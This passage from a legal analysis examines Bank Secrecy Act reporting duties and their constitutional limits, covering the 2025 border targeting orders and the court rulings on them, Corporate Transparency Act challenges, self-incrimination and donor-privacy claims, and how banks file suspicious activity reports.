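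### What $10,000 is worth now

The $10,000 threshold has not changed since Treasury issued the rule in 1972. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Price Index for urban consumers averaged 41.8 that year and 313.7 in 2024. By that measure, it took roughly $75,000 in 2024 to buy what $10,000 bought in 1972.

Inflation has greatly extended the reporting rule without any amendment. A cash payment for a used car can now reach a threshold that the Court called abnormally large in 1974. Powell had in mind a decision by Treasury to demand more, and it is unclear whether he would have counted inflation. A court could read the 1974 ruling as approving either the $10,000 figure itself or a rule confined to unusual transactions. The second reading fits the opinion better, since the Court relied partly on the transactions being "abnormally large" to explain why the reports were reasonable.

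Access to the reports has also widened. Agencies now search FinCEN's database instead of making written requests about particular investigations, and foreign law enforcement can use it too, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026). This makes Powell's worry about unreviewed discretion more serious, even for reports that banks have filed since the 1970s.

### Lower thresholds by order

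In 1988 Congress let Treasury require reports of transactions below $10,000 in particular places, because it was concerned that money launderers were keeping their transactions under the threshold. Section 5326 of the Act lets the Secretary issue what is now called a geographic targeting order (GTO), which imposes extra recordkeeping and reporting duties on businesses in a named area. The Secretary must find reasonable grounds to conclude that these duties are needed to carry out the Act or prevent evasion. The Secretary can choose the threshold, and an order lasts up to 180 days unless the Secretary renews it.

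This power resembles the clause about written orders that Treasury deleted from its regulations in 1973. Congress has since put a version of that clause in the statute, with a time limit and a required finding.

Treasury originally expected to use GTOs narrowly. When it issued rules for them in 1989, it said an order might cover an area as small as a few city blocks or as large as a major metropolitan area. Officials would identify the affected institutions and send each one the order by certified or registered mail. Businesses generally had to keep the order secret, because criminals who learned of it would go to a branch outside the area.

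Earlier orders usually followed a criminal investigation. In 1991, Treasury required one Houston money transmitter to report every transaction above $100, after an informant found evidence of wrongdoing and the IRS searched the business. A 1996 order covered cash transfers of $750 or more from the New York area to Colombia and the Dominican Republic. Prosecutors had already brought cases against several transmitters and their agents. In 2014, FinCEN required businesses in the Los Angeles Fashion District to report cash receipts of $3,000 or more. Weeks before, officers had raided businesses there and seized over $90 million in currency.

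The border order of March 2025 was much broader. It applied to money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California, with a combined population of more than one million. From April 14, these businesses had to file a CTR for every cash transaction between $200 and $10,000. Banks in the same ZIP codes kept the ordinary $10,000 threshold. The civil penalty for a willful violation could reach $71,545 per transaction, and criminal penalties included up to five years in prison. A negligent violation could cost $1,430.

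FinCEN said it wanted to find cash that Mexican drug cartels were laundering in small amounts. According to an internal memorandum, a $200 threshold would cover nearly all the transactions vulnerable to this while leaving out trivial ones. FinCEN selected ZIP codes by how close they were to the border and to crossings, and by how many reports above $10,000 businesses there had filed in 2024. It selected an El Paso ZIP code with 16,425 residents and 2,414 reports, but also one in Maverick County with 56,712 residents and only 25 reports.

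This order is a very large extension of the 1974 rule. It cut the nominal threshold by 98%, and since $200 is worth about $27 in 1972 money, the real threshold was less than one three-hundredth of the one the Court upheld. The order was temporary and local, and a report that someone cashed a $400 paycheck reveals little about her beliefs or associations. But it gives the government her name, address, social security number and occupation because she ran an ordinary errand. If Powell's phrase has any practical meaning, it is hard to see how this order could fall outside it.

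### The Texas ruling

Money services businesses sued in several courts. The Texas Association for Money Service Businesses objected that FinCEN had issued the order without any magistrate finding individualized probable cause. The government replied that the Supreme Court had rejected nearly identical claims in 1974.

Judge Fred Biery of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas disagreed. He explained why in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued on May 19, a week after he ruled from the bench. He compared the challenged order to using "a blunderbuss to target a fly" and found that it likely violated the Fourth Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions.

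Biery distinguished the 1974 decision in three main ways. Unlike the rule upheld then, which was uniform across the country and covered abnormally large transactions, the border order singled out certain businesses in certain places and covered most of what they did. It also imposed an immense burden, with small firms spending hours a day on reports. He read *Morton Salt* as limiting investigations as well as permitting them, because the Court said in that case that an investigation could be too sweeping and too unrelated to the matter under inquiry.

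His point about size is the best of these, since it comes directly from Rehnquist's reasons for calling the domestic reports reasonable. The point about uniformity is weaker, because the 1974 opinion did not rely on it and *Morton Salt* upheld a demand directed at twenty named companies and their trade association. A targeted demand can be easier to justify if the government has a reason to target those firms. The border order was unusual because it applied to a selected group without evidence against each member.

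Biery also considered customers' privacy. The government cited *Miller* and the third-party doctrine. He answered that courts must read *Miller* together with *Carpenter*, in which the Supreme Court had warned against extending old precedents uncritically to new situations. He declined to extend the 1974 ruling from $10,000 transactions to everyday ones of $200. But the Court in *Carpenter* also contrasted location data with bank records, and Biery's Fourth Amendment discussion does not explain why a cashed $200 paycheck is closer to a phone's location history than to a canceled check. It also does not address the 1974 holding that banks could not assert their customers' Fourth Amendment rights, or mention Powell's concurrence, which would have helped the plaintiffs.

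The ruling was preliminary and protected only the plaintiffs in the case. A second Texas judge adopted Biery's reasoning and blocked the order for another group of named plaintiffs on October 6, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. By then the $200 order had expired, but an injunction was still useful because FinCEN's next order exempted businesses that a court had protected from the first.

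The government appealed Biery's ruling to the Fifth Circuit, which heard argument on November 3, 2025. The judges seemed inclined to keep the injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025). Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod suggested that FinCEN's choice of places was "random", since it had left out ZIP codes five minutes away. Tan's case summary, *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025), lists the litigation as ongoing, and the Fifth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early October 2026. A decision on the Fourth Amendment would be the first from an appeals court on the $200 threshold, but the judges could avoid that question by deciding the case under the APA.

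### The California ruling

Novedades y Servicios, a small business in San Diego, cashes checks, sells money orders and sends money transfers, often for people who do not use banks. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a currency transaction report. Under the new order, it would have had to report at least 99% of its transactions.

Its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that each report would take 25 minutes, close to FinCEN's estimate of about 24 minutes for a business without automated filing. Her complaint put the work at roughly 15 to 17 hours a day, based on the number of checks she cashed. That figure may be too low, because the business handled at least 2,200 transactions a month when money transfers and money orders are included. At 25 minutes each, they would take over 900 hours a month. She said that during the week the order applied,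 at least half of the customers she explained it to in the store left. Some feared that the government would put them on a list of criminals. A competitor outside the covered area was a five-minute drive away.

A trial judge blocked the order for covered businesses throughout the Southern District of California, and on July 13, 2026, the Ninth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one. Section 5326 allows FinCEN to act by "order", which in administrative law normally settles a matter involving particular parties, while a rule sets policy for a whole class. Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, found that the border order was likely a rule because it applied to every money services business in the area, relied on general facts about cartels and resolved no dispute with any particular business. FinCEN could already lower the threshold by regulation, but only after publishing a proposal and considering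 public comments.

The majority also found that FinCEN had likely acted arbitrarily because nothing showed that it had considered the cost to businesses. The government's only evidence was a heavily redacted draft memorandum dated "March XX". Its lawyer could not tell the trial judge what the "XX" meant or whether anyone had issued the document.

Judge Kenneth Lee dissented on a different issue. He thought the business had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later repair, which a plaintiff must show to get a preliminary injunction. The ABA Banking Journal's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction against FinCEN’s border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026) says he faulted the plaintiffs for not calculating the cost of compliance or showing that it threatened the firm's survival.

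Neither the trial judge nor the appeals court decided whether the order violated the Fourth Amendment. Koh explained in a footnote that courts should avoid unnecessary constitutional questions, and her opinion does not cite the 1974 decision. Papers, Please! (2026), an advocacy site that welcomed the result, acknowledges that the courts left the search claim and customers' rights undecided. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN’s Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026) describes the decision as a procedural check on the government. In March 2026, another federal court struck down FinCEN's reporting rule for residential real estate on statutory grounds, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates FinCEN Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* reports.

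Koh's ruling could support a Fourth Amendment argument. The first requirement of the *Morton Salt* test is that the agency had authority to make its demand. If FinCEN lacked power to issue the border order, a court could also find the demand unreasonable. Koh did not take that step, and a court that has already found a statutory violation has little reason to. The argument would no longer apply if FinCEN adopted the same threshold through a proper regulation. Judges would then have to decide whether Treasury can require reports on nearly all of a business's transactions.

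FinCEN's second order, issued in September 2025, raised the threshold to $1,000 and added two Arizona counties and more of Texas. A third order kept the $1,000 threshold, added more counties in Arizona and New Mexico, and was due to run until September 2, 2026. That threshold is about $133 in 1972 dollars, still far below the one upheld in 1974, but it exempts many of the small paychecks and transfers that made the first order so burdensome. The government told the Ninth Circuit that only the $200 order was before it, so the July ruling did not directly address the later orders.

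The lower thresholds also change who can sue. In 1974 the depositors failed because few people make cash transactions of $10,000. Under the border orders, someone who regularly cashes a paycheck can easily show that the government will receive a report about her. She would have the standing that the earlier plaintiffs lacked, but she would still have to overcome *Miller*.

### A hearing before the penalty

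Businesses have another possible argument, from *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to police on demand, and made it a crime to refuse. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because owners had no chance for pre-compliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker reviews a demand before the owner risks punishment for refusing it. The Court did not question the duty to keep the registers.

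A money services business could argue that it is in a worse position than the hotels. It must provide information about each reportable transaction or face a penalty, yet no judge or hearing officer has considered whether the demand is reasonable. With a $200 threshold, this is more than a technical complaint because the business must file so many reports.

The government has good answers. The 1974 Court upheld automatic reports without requiring any such review, and *Patel* did not overrule it. The Court in *Patel* was also concerned that officers could use repeated inspections to harass a particular owner, which is less of a danger when a published rule applies to everyone in a category. And a business can challenge a reporting rule in court before it takes effect. The Texas association sued on April 1, 2025, and obtained a temporary order three days before the $200 threshold took effect.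 A lawsuit is expensive for a shop with one person on duty, but it does provide review by a neutral judge. Biery did not rely on *Patel* in his Fourth Amendment analysis.

### Company ownership reports

The Corporate Transparency Act (CTA), passed in 2021, raised similar questions about a different kind of report. It required many companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them, regardless of their transactions, so that investigators could identify the people behind shell companies. Treasury has since narrowed the duty by regulation to certain foreign companies, but litigation over the original law continued.

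In December 2025, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act against a Fourth Amendment challenge, describing the duty as a "uniform and limited reporting requirement". A federal judge in Michigan had held that March that the law required unreasonable searches.

Both sides can draw on the 1974 decision. Defenders can point to its ruling that corporations have no unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret, and can argue that the short list of clearly defined facts to be reported fits *Morton Salt* well. Opponents can reply that the Court approved reports on unusual transactions that Congress had linked to crime, whereas forming a small company is ordinary. The information also concerns the individuals behind the company, who have stronger privacy rights than the company does.

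A win for the CTA would not necessarily save the border order, because the two differ on both of the qualities the Eleventh Circuit named. Under the CTA, a company could file an ownership report once and update it when something changed. Under the border order, Novedades would have had to file thousands of reports a month, while a competitor a few minutes away filed none.

On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two cases challenging the CTA, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The refusal is not a ruling on the merits. The Eleventh Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but judges elsewhere may disagree with it unless their own appeals court has ruled.

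## Self-incrimination and First Amendment claims the Court did not decide

Near the end of his opinion, Justice Rehnquist wrote that the plaintiffs had "failed to state a claim for relief under the First, Fourth, and Fifth Amendments". He was speaking only of the record in those appeals, which was too thin for the Court to decide many of the claims, so the sentence is not a ruling that the Act complies with all three amendments. The table shows how the U.S. Supreme Court handled each claim. Page numbers refer to volume 416 of the *United States Reports*.

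| Duty | Claimant | Claim | Outcome | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordkeeping | Banks | Due process, including cost | Rejected on the merits | 45–50 |
| Recordkeeping | Banks, for depositors | Records weaken a challenge to an IRS summons | Premature | 51–52 |
| Recordkeeping | Banks and depositors | Unreasonable search or seizure | Rejected on the merits | 52–54 |
| Recordkeeping | Banks | Self-incrimination | Rejected on the merits | 55 |
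| Recordkeeping | Depositors | Self-incrimination | Rejected on the merits | 55 |
| Recordkeeping | ACLU | Freedom of association | Premature | 55–57 |
| Recordkeeping | California Bankers Association | Customers' First Amendment privacy and anonymity | No separate ruling | 43 (claim described) |
| Foreign reports | Bank, depositors and ACLU | Unreasonable search or seizure | Rejected on the merits | 59–63 |
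| Foreign reports | Depositors | Self-incrimination | Premature | 72–74 |
| Foreign reports | ACLU | Freedom of association | Premature | 75–76 |
| Domestic reports | Banks | Unreasonable search or seizure | Rejected on the merits | 63–67 |
| Domestic reports | Depositors | Unreasonable search or seizure | No standing | 67–69 |
| Domestic reports | Banks, for customers | Unreasonable search or seizure | No standing | 69 |
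| Domestic reports | Banks | No notice to customers | Rejected on the merits | 69–70 |
| Domestic reports | Depositors | No notice to customers | No standing | 70 |
| Domestic reports | Depositors | Self-incrimination | Premature | 75 |
| Domestic reports | ACLU | Freedom of association | Premature | 75–76 |
| Both kinds of report | Banks | Self-incrimination | Rejected on the merits | 71 |
| Both kinds of report | Banks, for customers | Self-incrimination | No standing | 71–72 |

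The Court rejected on the merits every claim that a bank made about its own rights. Of the customers' challenges to the reporting rules, it decided only the Fourth Amendment challenge to foreign reports.

In footnote 28, on page 68, Rehnquist wrote that he did not "mean to imply that such claims would be meritorious", but he did not say that they would fail either. The caution applies to every claim the Court dismissed for lack of standing. A lawyer who cites the 1974 decision as rejecting a customer's self-incrimination challenge to cash reports is therefore mistaken, because the Court did not decide that claim.

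### Why the privilege did not stop recordkeeping

The banks' own self-incrimination claim was the easiest to reject because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Court had held this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) and later said the same of labor unions. An incorporated bank therefore cannot refuse to keep a record or file a report on the ground that the document might show it broke the law.

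Depositors have the privilege against self-incrimination, but the banks were making the records. The Court relied on the rule that a person's Fifth Amendment rights are not violated when someone else produces the evidence against him. It had applied the rule a year earlier in *Couch v. United States* (1973), where the IRS demanded a restaurant owner's business records from the accountant she had given them to. The clause prevents the government from forcing a person to supply evidence against himself, and a depositor is not forced to do anything when his bank films a check.

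The same reasoning would seem to defeat a challenge to the domestic reports, since the bank files those too. Yet later in the opinion the Court left open "to what extent, if any," a depositor might claim the privilege because of a report by his bank. Rehnquist did not explain why, but one possible reason is that a bank often cannot complete the form from its own files. It has to ask the customer about his occupation and whom he is acting for, so the customer supplies those facts himself if he answers. The government could reply that he was not required to deposit the cash.

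Lower courts later rejected the customers' argument. In a 1992 case, the Fifth Circuit quoted a trial judge who saw no way for the currency reporting rules to violate a customer's "personal privilege against self-incrimination". The judge also said that the information banks must report does not necessarily implicate anyone in a crime. The Fifth Circuit had not ruled on the question before, but it noted that the Second, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had rejected the argument.

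### Objecting to one question at a time

The foreign reports raised a more serious problem because the traveler or account holder has to fill in the form himself. Some of the depositors in the 1974 case clearly would have to report, but the Court called their claims premature because none had alleged that any particular answer would incriminate him.

Rehnquist took this approach from *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), which held that the privilege did not excuse a bootlegger from filing an income tax return. The bootlegger could have objected to particular questions on the return, but he could not "draw a conjurer's circle around the whole matter" and file nothing. Rehnquist reasoned that a depositor should likewise claim the privilege for specific items under the Bank Secrecy Act. If the Secretary overruled the claim, a court could then consider it.

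The depositors relied instead on three decisions from 1968. In *Marchetti v. United States* and *Grosso v. United States*, federal tax law required professional gamblers to identify themselves, although gambling was a crime in nearly every state. In *Haynes v. United States*, the law required registration of certain firearms, mainly by people who already possessed them illegally. The Court upheld the privilege in all three cases. Objecting to a single question would have done little to protect these defendants, because filing the form at all would have incriminated them.

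Rehnquist distinguished the three cases only by their procedure. Each defendant had raised the privilege as a defense to a duty to report particular information, while the depositors were suing in advance. He compared the depositors to Communist Party officers whose claims the Court had refused to hear in 1961, before the law required them to register. The Court had sided with party members in *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), but only after the government obtained orders naming them. Rehnquist thus avoided the harder question of whether a form about moving money is more like a tax return or a gambler's registration.

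Postponing the self-incrimination question leaves people who must file reports at risk. A traveler who leaves one answer blank and claims the privilege alerts customs officers to what they should investigate. If he files nothing, he risks prosecution and the loss of his money.

Justice Douglas noted that the Act provided for use immunity, which might have reduced this danger by stopping prosecutors from using a person's compelled statements, or evidence derived from them, against him. Douglas thought the Fifth Amendment required broader immunity, but the Court had ruled otherwise in 1972, so he did not base his dissent on that view. The majority did not rely on the immunity provision.

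### A suitcase at the Vermont border

A case with an actual defendant soon followed. On March 30, 1975, Delia Aguilar San Juan was on a bus from Canada when customs inspectors at Highgate Springs, Vermont, found $77,500 in two brown paper packages in her bag. She had told an inspector that the packages contained books. She refused to fill in the form for reporting money carried across the border, and the government charged her with willfully failing to file it.

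In *United States v. San Juan* (1975), Judge Albert Coffrin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont held that *Shultz* (1974) settled the defendant's Fourth Amendment claim but not her First and Fifth Amendment claims. On the Fifth Amendment claim, he first concluded that the reporting form exposed her to a real danger of incrimination. Congress wanted these reports partly to catch criminals, and he called its purposes "fundamentally prosecutorial".

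Coffrin also refused to apply the required-records exception, which would have been the government's simplest way to win. The exception comes from *Shapiro*, the wartime price control case that Rehnquist had used to uphold recordkeeping. It removes the privilege from records that are a proper subject of regulation, that people ordinarily keep, and that have some public character. Coffrin found that the border form met none of these conditions.

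He then weighed the public need for the reports against the risk to the traveler, using the balancing test from *California v. Byers* (1971), in which the Supreme Court let California require drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. The risk seemed modest to him for three reasons. The duty applied to everyone who carried more than $5,000 across the border, and most such people were innocent. The questions were neutral, covering such things as the traveler's name and route, the amount of money, and whom the traveler was acting for. And a traveler could avoid the form by carrying $5,000 or less on each trip. He upheld the requirement mainly because the government already had exceptional powers at the border to demand invoices and manifests.

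Part of this reasoning is weaker now that Congress has made it a crime to split up a shipment of money to avoid the report, because a traveler can no longer legally use the alternative Coffrin described. His reliance on the government's power at the border is also questionable. That power justifies opening a suitcase more clearly than it justifies making the owner answer questions that could help convict her.

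Coffrin dealt with the First Amendment claim briefly. The form asked whether San Juan was acting for somebody else and, if so, for that person's name, address and occupation. He thought the answers would reveal at most a financial relationship, unlike a membership list, and found no evidence that answering would deter her from associating with anyone. But the packages also contained letters indicating that the money was for underground political work in the Philippines, then under martial law. If San Juan was carrying the money for a political ally, an honest answer would have identified that person to the US government. A court with a fuller record might have found this claim harder to decide.

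In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the foreign reporting requirement against the Fourth Amendment challenge and left the self-incrimination and association claims for later. People soon began to misread the decision. Reason's *Money* (1976) stated that the Court had not touched the requirement.

A jury convicted San Juan, and Coffrin sentenced her to a year in prison, with all but 30 days suspended, and three years of probation. The Second Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. San Juan* (1976) and ordered the charge dismissed. At trial, prosecutors had insisted that the crime took place on the bus. But the inspector there had asked only whether she was bringing "items" from Canada, without mentioning cash or giving her a form. Officers explained the reporting rule in the customs house, only after they had taken the money. They also told her that the government would keep it whether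 or not she signed.

On appeal, the government argued for the first time that the jury could have convicted her for what happened in either place. The judges found this unfair because she had prepared her case around what happened on the bus. They also held that, to prove a willful violation, the government should make some effort to tell travelers about the rule. They called some of her constitutional arguments "quite substantial" but did not decide them. Coffrin's opinion is therefore a reasoned ruling by one trial judge that no higher court approved or rejected in that case.

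### How the appeals courts answered

The Second Circuit reached the Fifth Amendment question three years later. Zeev Dichne, an import-export broker, had agreed to help an insurance salesman move $2 million out of the country. The money had apparently been stolen from a fund for union members' health and welfare claims. In October 1976, Dichne and his associates deposited $400,000 in cash at a Los Angeles bank. They did not know that one of the men helping them was an informer and another an undercover customs agent.

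They received a cashier's check for $375,000, which Dichne took to London without reporting it. While he waited at the airport, he was given notice of a kind San Juan had not received: an inspector read the reporting rule over the loudspeakers four times, and large posters explained it throughout the departure area.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Dichne* (1979), Judge Leonard Moore drew his test from *Albertson* and *Byers*. Under that test, a reporting law is vulnerable to a self-incrimination challenge if it targets a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities" in an area full of criminal laws, so that a truthful answer may admit an essential part of a crime. Moore found that the currency form had none of these features. It applied to every traveler with more than $5,000, and carrying that much money was legal. Any crime the form exposed would be separate, such as the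 theft that produced the cash. He also gave weight to the government's interest in tax and regulatory enforcement. The court affirmed Dichne's conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in March 1980.

Moore's test measures the risk to travelers in general, which makes most disclosure laws look safe. Dichne's own risk was considerable, since the form included a question about whom he was carrying the money for. Under *Sullivan*, Dichne could have filed the form and claimed the privilege on that question, which partly answers this concern. Coffrin had said in a footnote that San Juan could have done the same. Because Dichne filed nothing, his case supports the duty to file a form but not a duty to answer every question on it.

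Lucille Ann Des Jardins made a similar argument in the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Des Jardins* (1984). She had told a customs agent at Los Angeles airport that she was carrying about $3,000, and a search then found another $8,000 in a money belt. She argued that Congress had designed the report as a tool for criminal investigators and that it could become key evidence against the person who filed it. The court looked for a "real and appreciable" danger of incrimination, weighed it against the public need for the report, and affirmed her conviction for failing to file.

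Congress then raised the border threshold to $10,000 and increased the penalties. A man charged with willfully failing to report about $147,102 in cash leaving the country argued that these amendments changed the Fifth Amendment analysis. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected the argument in *United States v. Russell* (1985).

### Records of foreign accounts

Owners of foreign accounts face a more difficult self-incrimination problem. Treasury requires them to keep records that include the name on each account, the foreign bank's name and address, and the highest value of the account during the year. A grand jury can subpoena those records. An owner who produces them may prove that he hid an account from the IRS. If he denies having any, he may be admitting that he broke the recordkeeping rule.

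A man the court called M.H. refused to do either, and a trial judge ordered him to comply. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2011 under the required-records exception. Another owner made the same argument in the Second Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Subpoena Dated February 2, 2012* and also lost.

These rulings help the government more than the border cases do. *Dichne* depended partly on the risk of incrimination being small, but under the required-records exception, the government can demand a document even if it is almost certain to incriminate the person who kept it.

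The exception also fits account records better than San Juan's customs form, because people ordinarily keep the name and number of their own bank account but don't have a completed customs form until an officer asks for one. The cases are harder to reconcile on the Act's purpose. Coffrin thought the border reports fell outside the exception because the Act aimed to catch criminals, but the same Act requires the account records. The later courts gave more weight to the Act's tax and regulatory uses.

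People who fail to file the annual foreign-account report (FBAR) have had no more success. In the case covered in Tax Notes' *Fifth Amendment Doesn’t Insulate Couple From FBAR Penalties*, the court quoted *Byers* for the principle that the "mere possibility of incrimination" does not defeat a disclosure requirement of this kind.

### The ACLU's members and donors

The ACLU argued that requiring its bank to film donors' checks violated the First Amendment because the government could use the film to identify the donors, much as Alabama had tried to identify the NAACP's members through its membership list. The Court accepted that an organization can assert its members' right to associate privately. But it said that a strong enough government interest could override that right, and that it could not weigh the two until officials asked for the records. In every precedent the ACLU cited, someone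 had already served a subpoena or summons.

Rehnquist also cited *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Court refused to hear a challenge to the Army's collection of information about civilian political activity. The plaintiffs said the program's existence discouraged them from speaking and organizing. Rehnquist thought the ACLU's fear was "a good deal more remote", because the copies of its checks were still at the bank.

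The ACLU replied that a bank could comply with a subpoena without telling it, or let an agent look at the records informally. Rehnquist answered in a footnote that nothing in the record showed an attempt to obtain the ACLU's records, and he gave no opinion on whether the law would require notice. An organization in this position cannot sue until it knows about the demand, which the bank and the government may have no duty to disclose. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 gave many customers a right to notice, but it covers only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it would not protect the ACLU itself.

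Rehnquist acknowledged that the reporting rules made the ACLU's First Amendment claim somewhat more concrete, because reports go to the government without a subpoena. But the ACLU had not alleged large cash transactions, foreign accounts or money from abroad, so it could not show that any report would mention it.

A group that deposited more than $10,000 in cash after a fundraising event would have a much better case for standing. Its claim on the merits might still be modest, because the bank's report would name the organization and the person who brought in the cash but not the donors, although a film of the group's checks would identify donors.

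Justice Marshall thought the ACLU had already shown enough. He considered the microfilm in effect an easily accessible list of its contributors, and thought people who wanted to stay anonymous would give less freely if they knew the list existed. He wrote that the threat of disclosure "may deter the exercise of First Amendment rights as potently as disclosure itself". He also thought the majority had the burden backward, because the government should have had to show why it needed such a list before ordering banks to make one, and it had made no such showing.

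Marshall did not identify any donor who had stopped giving, so his prediction is hard to test. He did show that officials used bank records to investigate political groups. One of his examples was *Pollard v. Roberts* (1968), in which a court blocked an Arkansas prosecutor from obtaining the Republican Party's bank records. Another was a Senate subcommittee's subpoena for the bank records of the United States Servicemen's Fund, a group that opposed the Vietnam War.

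In the second example, the Fund had won in the court of appeals when Marshall wrote. The Supreme Court reversed in 1975, holding that the Constitution's protection for legislative activity prevented courts from blocking the subpoena. The subpoena gave the Fund the concrete dispute that the ACLU lacked, but the Fund still could not get a court to protect its donors.

### Donor privacy after *Bonta*

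The Supreme Court moved closer to Marshall's view in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, which they already reported to the IRS. The state, which was supposed to keep the lists confidential, said it needed them to investigate fraud. The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities, including those whose donors had no particular reason to fear exposure.

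Chief Justice John Roberts applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. The disclosure requirement must also be narrowly tailored to that interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option. California failed this test because it collected sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities each year but rarely used it to begin an investigation. It could have asked for the lists when it had a reason to look at a particular charity. The Court also said that a risk of discouraging association was enough to trigger First Amendment protection, even when the state did not publish the names.

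*Bonta* helps anyone who wants to revive the ACLU's claim. Like California in that case, Treasury collects a lot of information in advance because some of it may prove useful, and Marshall's complaint that the government had shown no need for the ACLU's records resembles the Court's reasoning in *Bonta*. A challenger today would probably not have to prove that particular donors had stayed away.

But *Bonta* did not overrule the 1974 decision, and the two laws differ greatly. California demanded donor lists themselves, while the Bank Secrecy Act requires information about transactions and reveals political ties only incidentally. The government can also cite Congress's finding that criminals misuse large cash transactions, and a reporting threshold that excludes most donations. Roberts noted that tax collection might raise different issues from California's rule. A challenge would be most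 plausible against a reporting rule that identified many small donors to a political or religious group.

### Whether a report is compelled speech

The plaintiffs' appeal invoked freedom of speech as well as freedom of association, but the Court's First Amendment discussion covers only association. The Court never considered whether Treasury compels a bank to speak by requiring it to fill in a report. The banks came closest to this argument when they complained, under the Due Process Clause, that they had to act as government agents in watching their customers. The Court answered that banks are parties to the transactions. That answer would not resolve a First Amendment claim, because a party to a transaction may still object to speaking about it.

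Courts do not normally treat a decision as precedent on a point that nobody argued, so the 1974 ruling does not establish that these reports satisfy the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech. The ruling may still influence a judge, because it shows that banks have filed the reports for decades with the Court's approval.

The best-known compelled-speech cases concern statements of belief, such as the flag salute that *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) barred schools from requiring. A currency report differs because the bank only states facts about a transaction to a government agency and does not have to endorse a message or address the public. A rule that treated every official form as suspect would also threaten tax returns, one of the consequences that worried Rehnquist in his Fourth Amendment analysis.

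A form that asks only for facts can still raise a First Amendment problem. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity, holding that the First Amendment protects people from being compelled to state facts as well as opinions.

The same opinion contains some of the best support for reporting duties. The Court suggested that North Carolina could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file with the state, which would inform donors without forcing anyone to deliver an unwanted message. The Court was describing a less burdensome alternative, so it did not decide whether a filing duty is always valid. But its suggestion implies that the justices saw filing a form with the government as a much smaller burden than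 reading a script to a customer.

The comparison works best for a currency report, where the bank enters an amount, a date and a name. It is less helpful when the government requires a company to write down its own judgment about someone else.

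## Reporting suspicion about customers

To decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a bank has to judge whether a customer's behavior makes sense, so two careful banks could reach different decisions about the same deposits. For a currency transaction report (CTR), it only has to compare an amount of cash with a threshold. A bank that files a SAR must also explain to the government what looks wrong.

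### The 1992 statute and the 1996 rules

Banks were reporting suspected crimes before Congress added the duty to the Bank Secrecy Act. Their regulators required them to file criminal referral forms, and each regulator had its own version. In 1992 the Annunzio-Wylie Act let Treasury require financial institutions to report "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law ...". Congress did not define "suspicious", which became important in 2026.

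FinCEN and the banking regulators issued coordinated rules that took effect on April 1, 1996. From then on, banks sent a single form to FinCEN. Under FinCEN's rule, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise where it came from.
- The customer is trying to evade the Act's requirements, for example by splitting up cash deposits to avoid a CTR.
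- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank has examined the facts without finding a reasonable explanation.

A bank can break the rule without suspecting anyone, because the words "reason to suspect" also cover cases where the facts it had should have made it suspicious. The test for unusual transactions is also very broad, since the bank does not have to connect the customer to any particular crime. This test resembles the pre-1970 rule on unusual cash dealings but covers every kind of payment.

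Casinos, money services businesses, securities brokers, mutual funds, insurance companies and some lenders now have similar duties. Investment advisers are due to take on these duties on January 1, 2028, after FinCEN delayed the rule that covers them.

### From alert to report

Most reviews begin with an alert from software that looks for patterns such as money moving quickly in and out of an account. A teller's concern or a subpoena can also start one. An analyst compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer's job, business and past transactions, and may ask the customer to explain it. Most alerts do not lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, reported in 2018 that 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts.

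If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank checks it against the dollar thresholds for reporting. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, banks have no minimum for abuse by insiders and a minimum of $5,000 or $25,000 for other violations, depending on the type of violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect. The threshold for money services businesses is generally $2,000.

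The bank then fills in the form, including a narrative in its own words. FinCEN expects the narrative to cover who was involved, what they did, when, where and how, and why the bank finds it suspicious. The narrative, which has no equivalent in a CTR, gives investigators the bank's theory of the customer's conduct as well as the facts.

The bank normally has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. For an urgent matter, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. It must keep a copy of the SAR and the supporting documents for five years.

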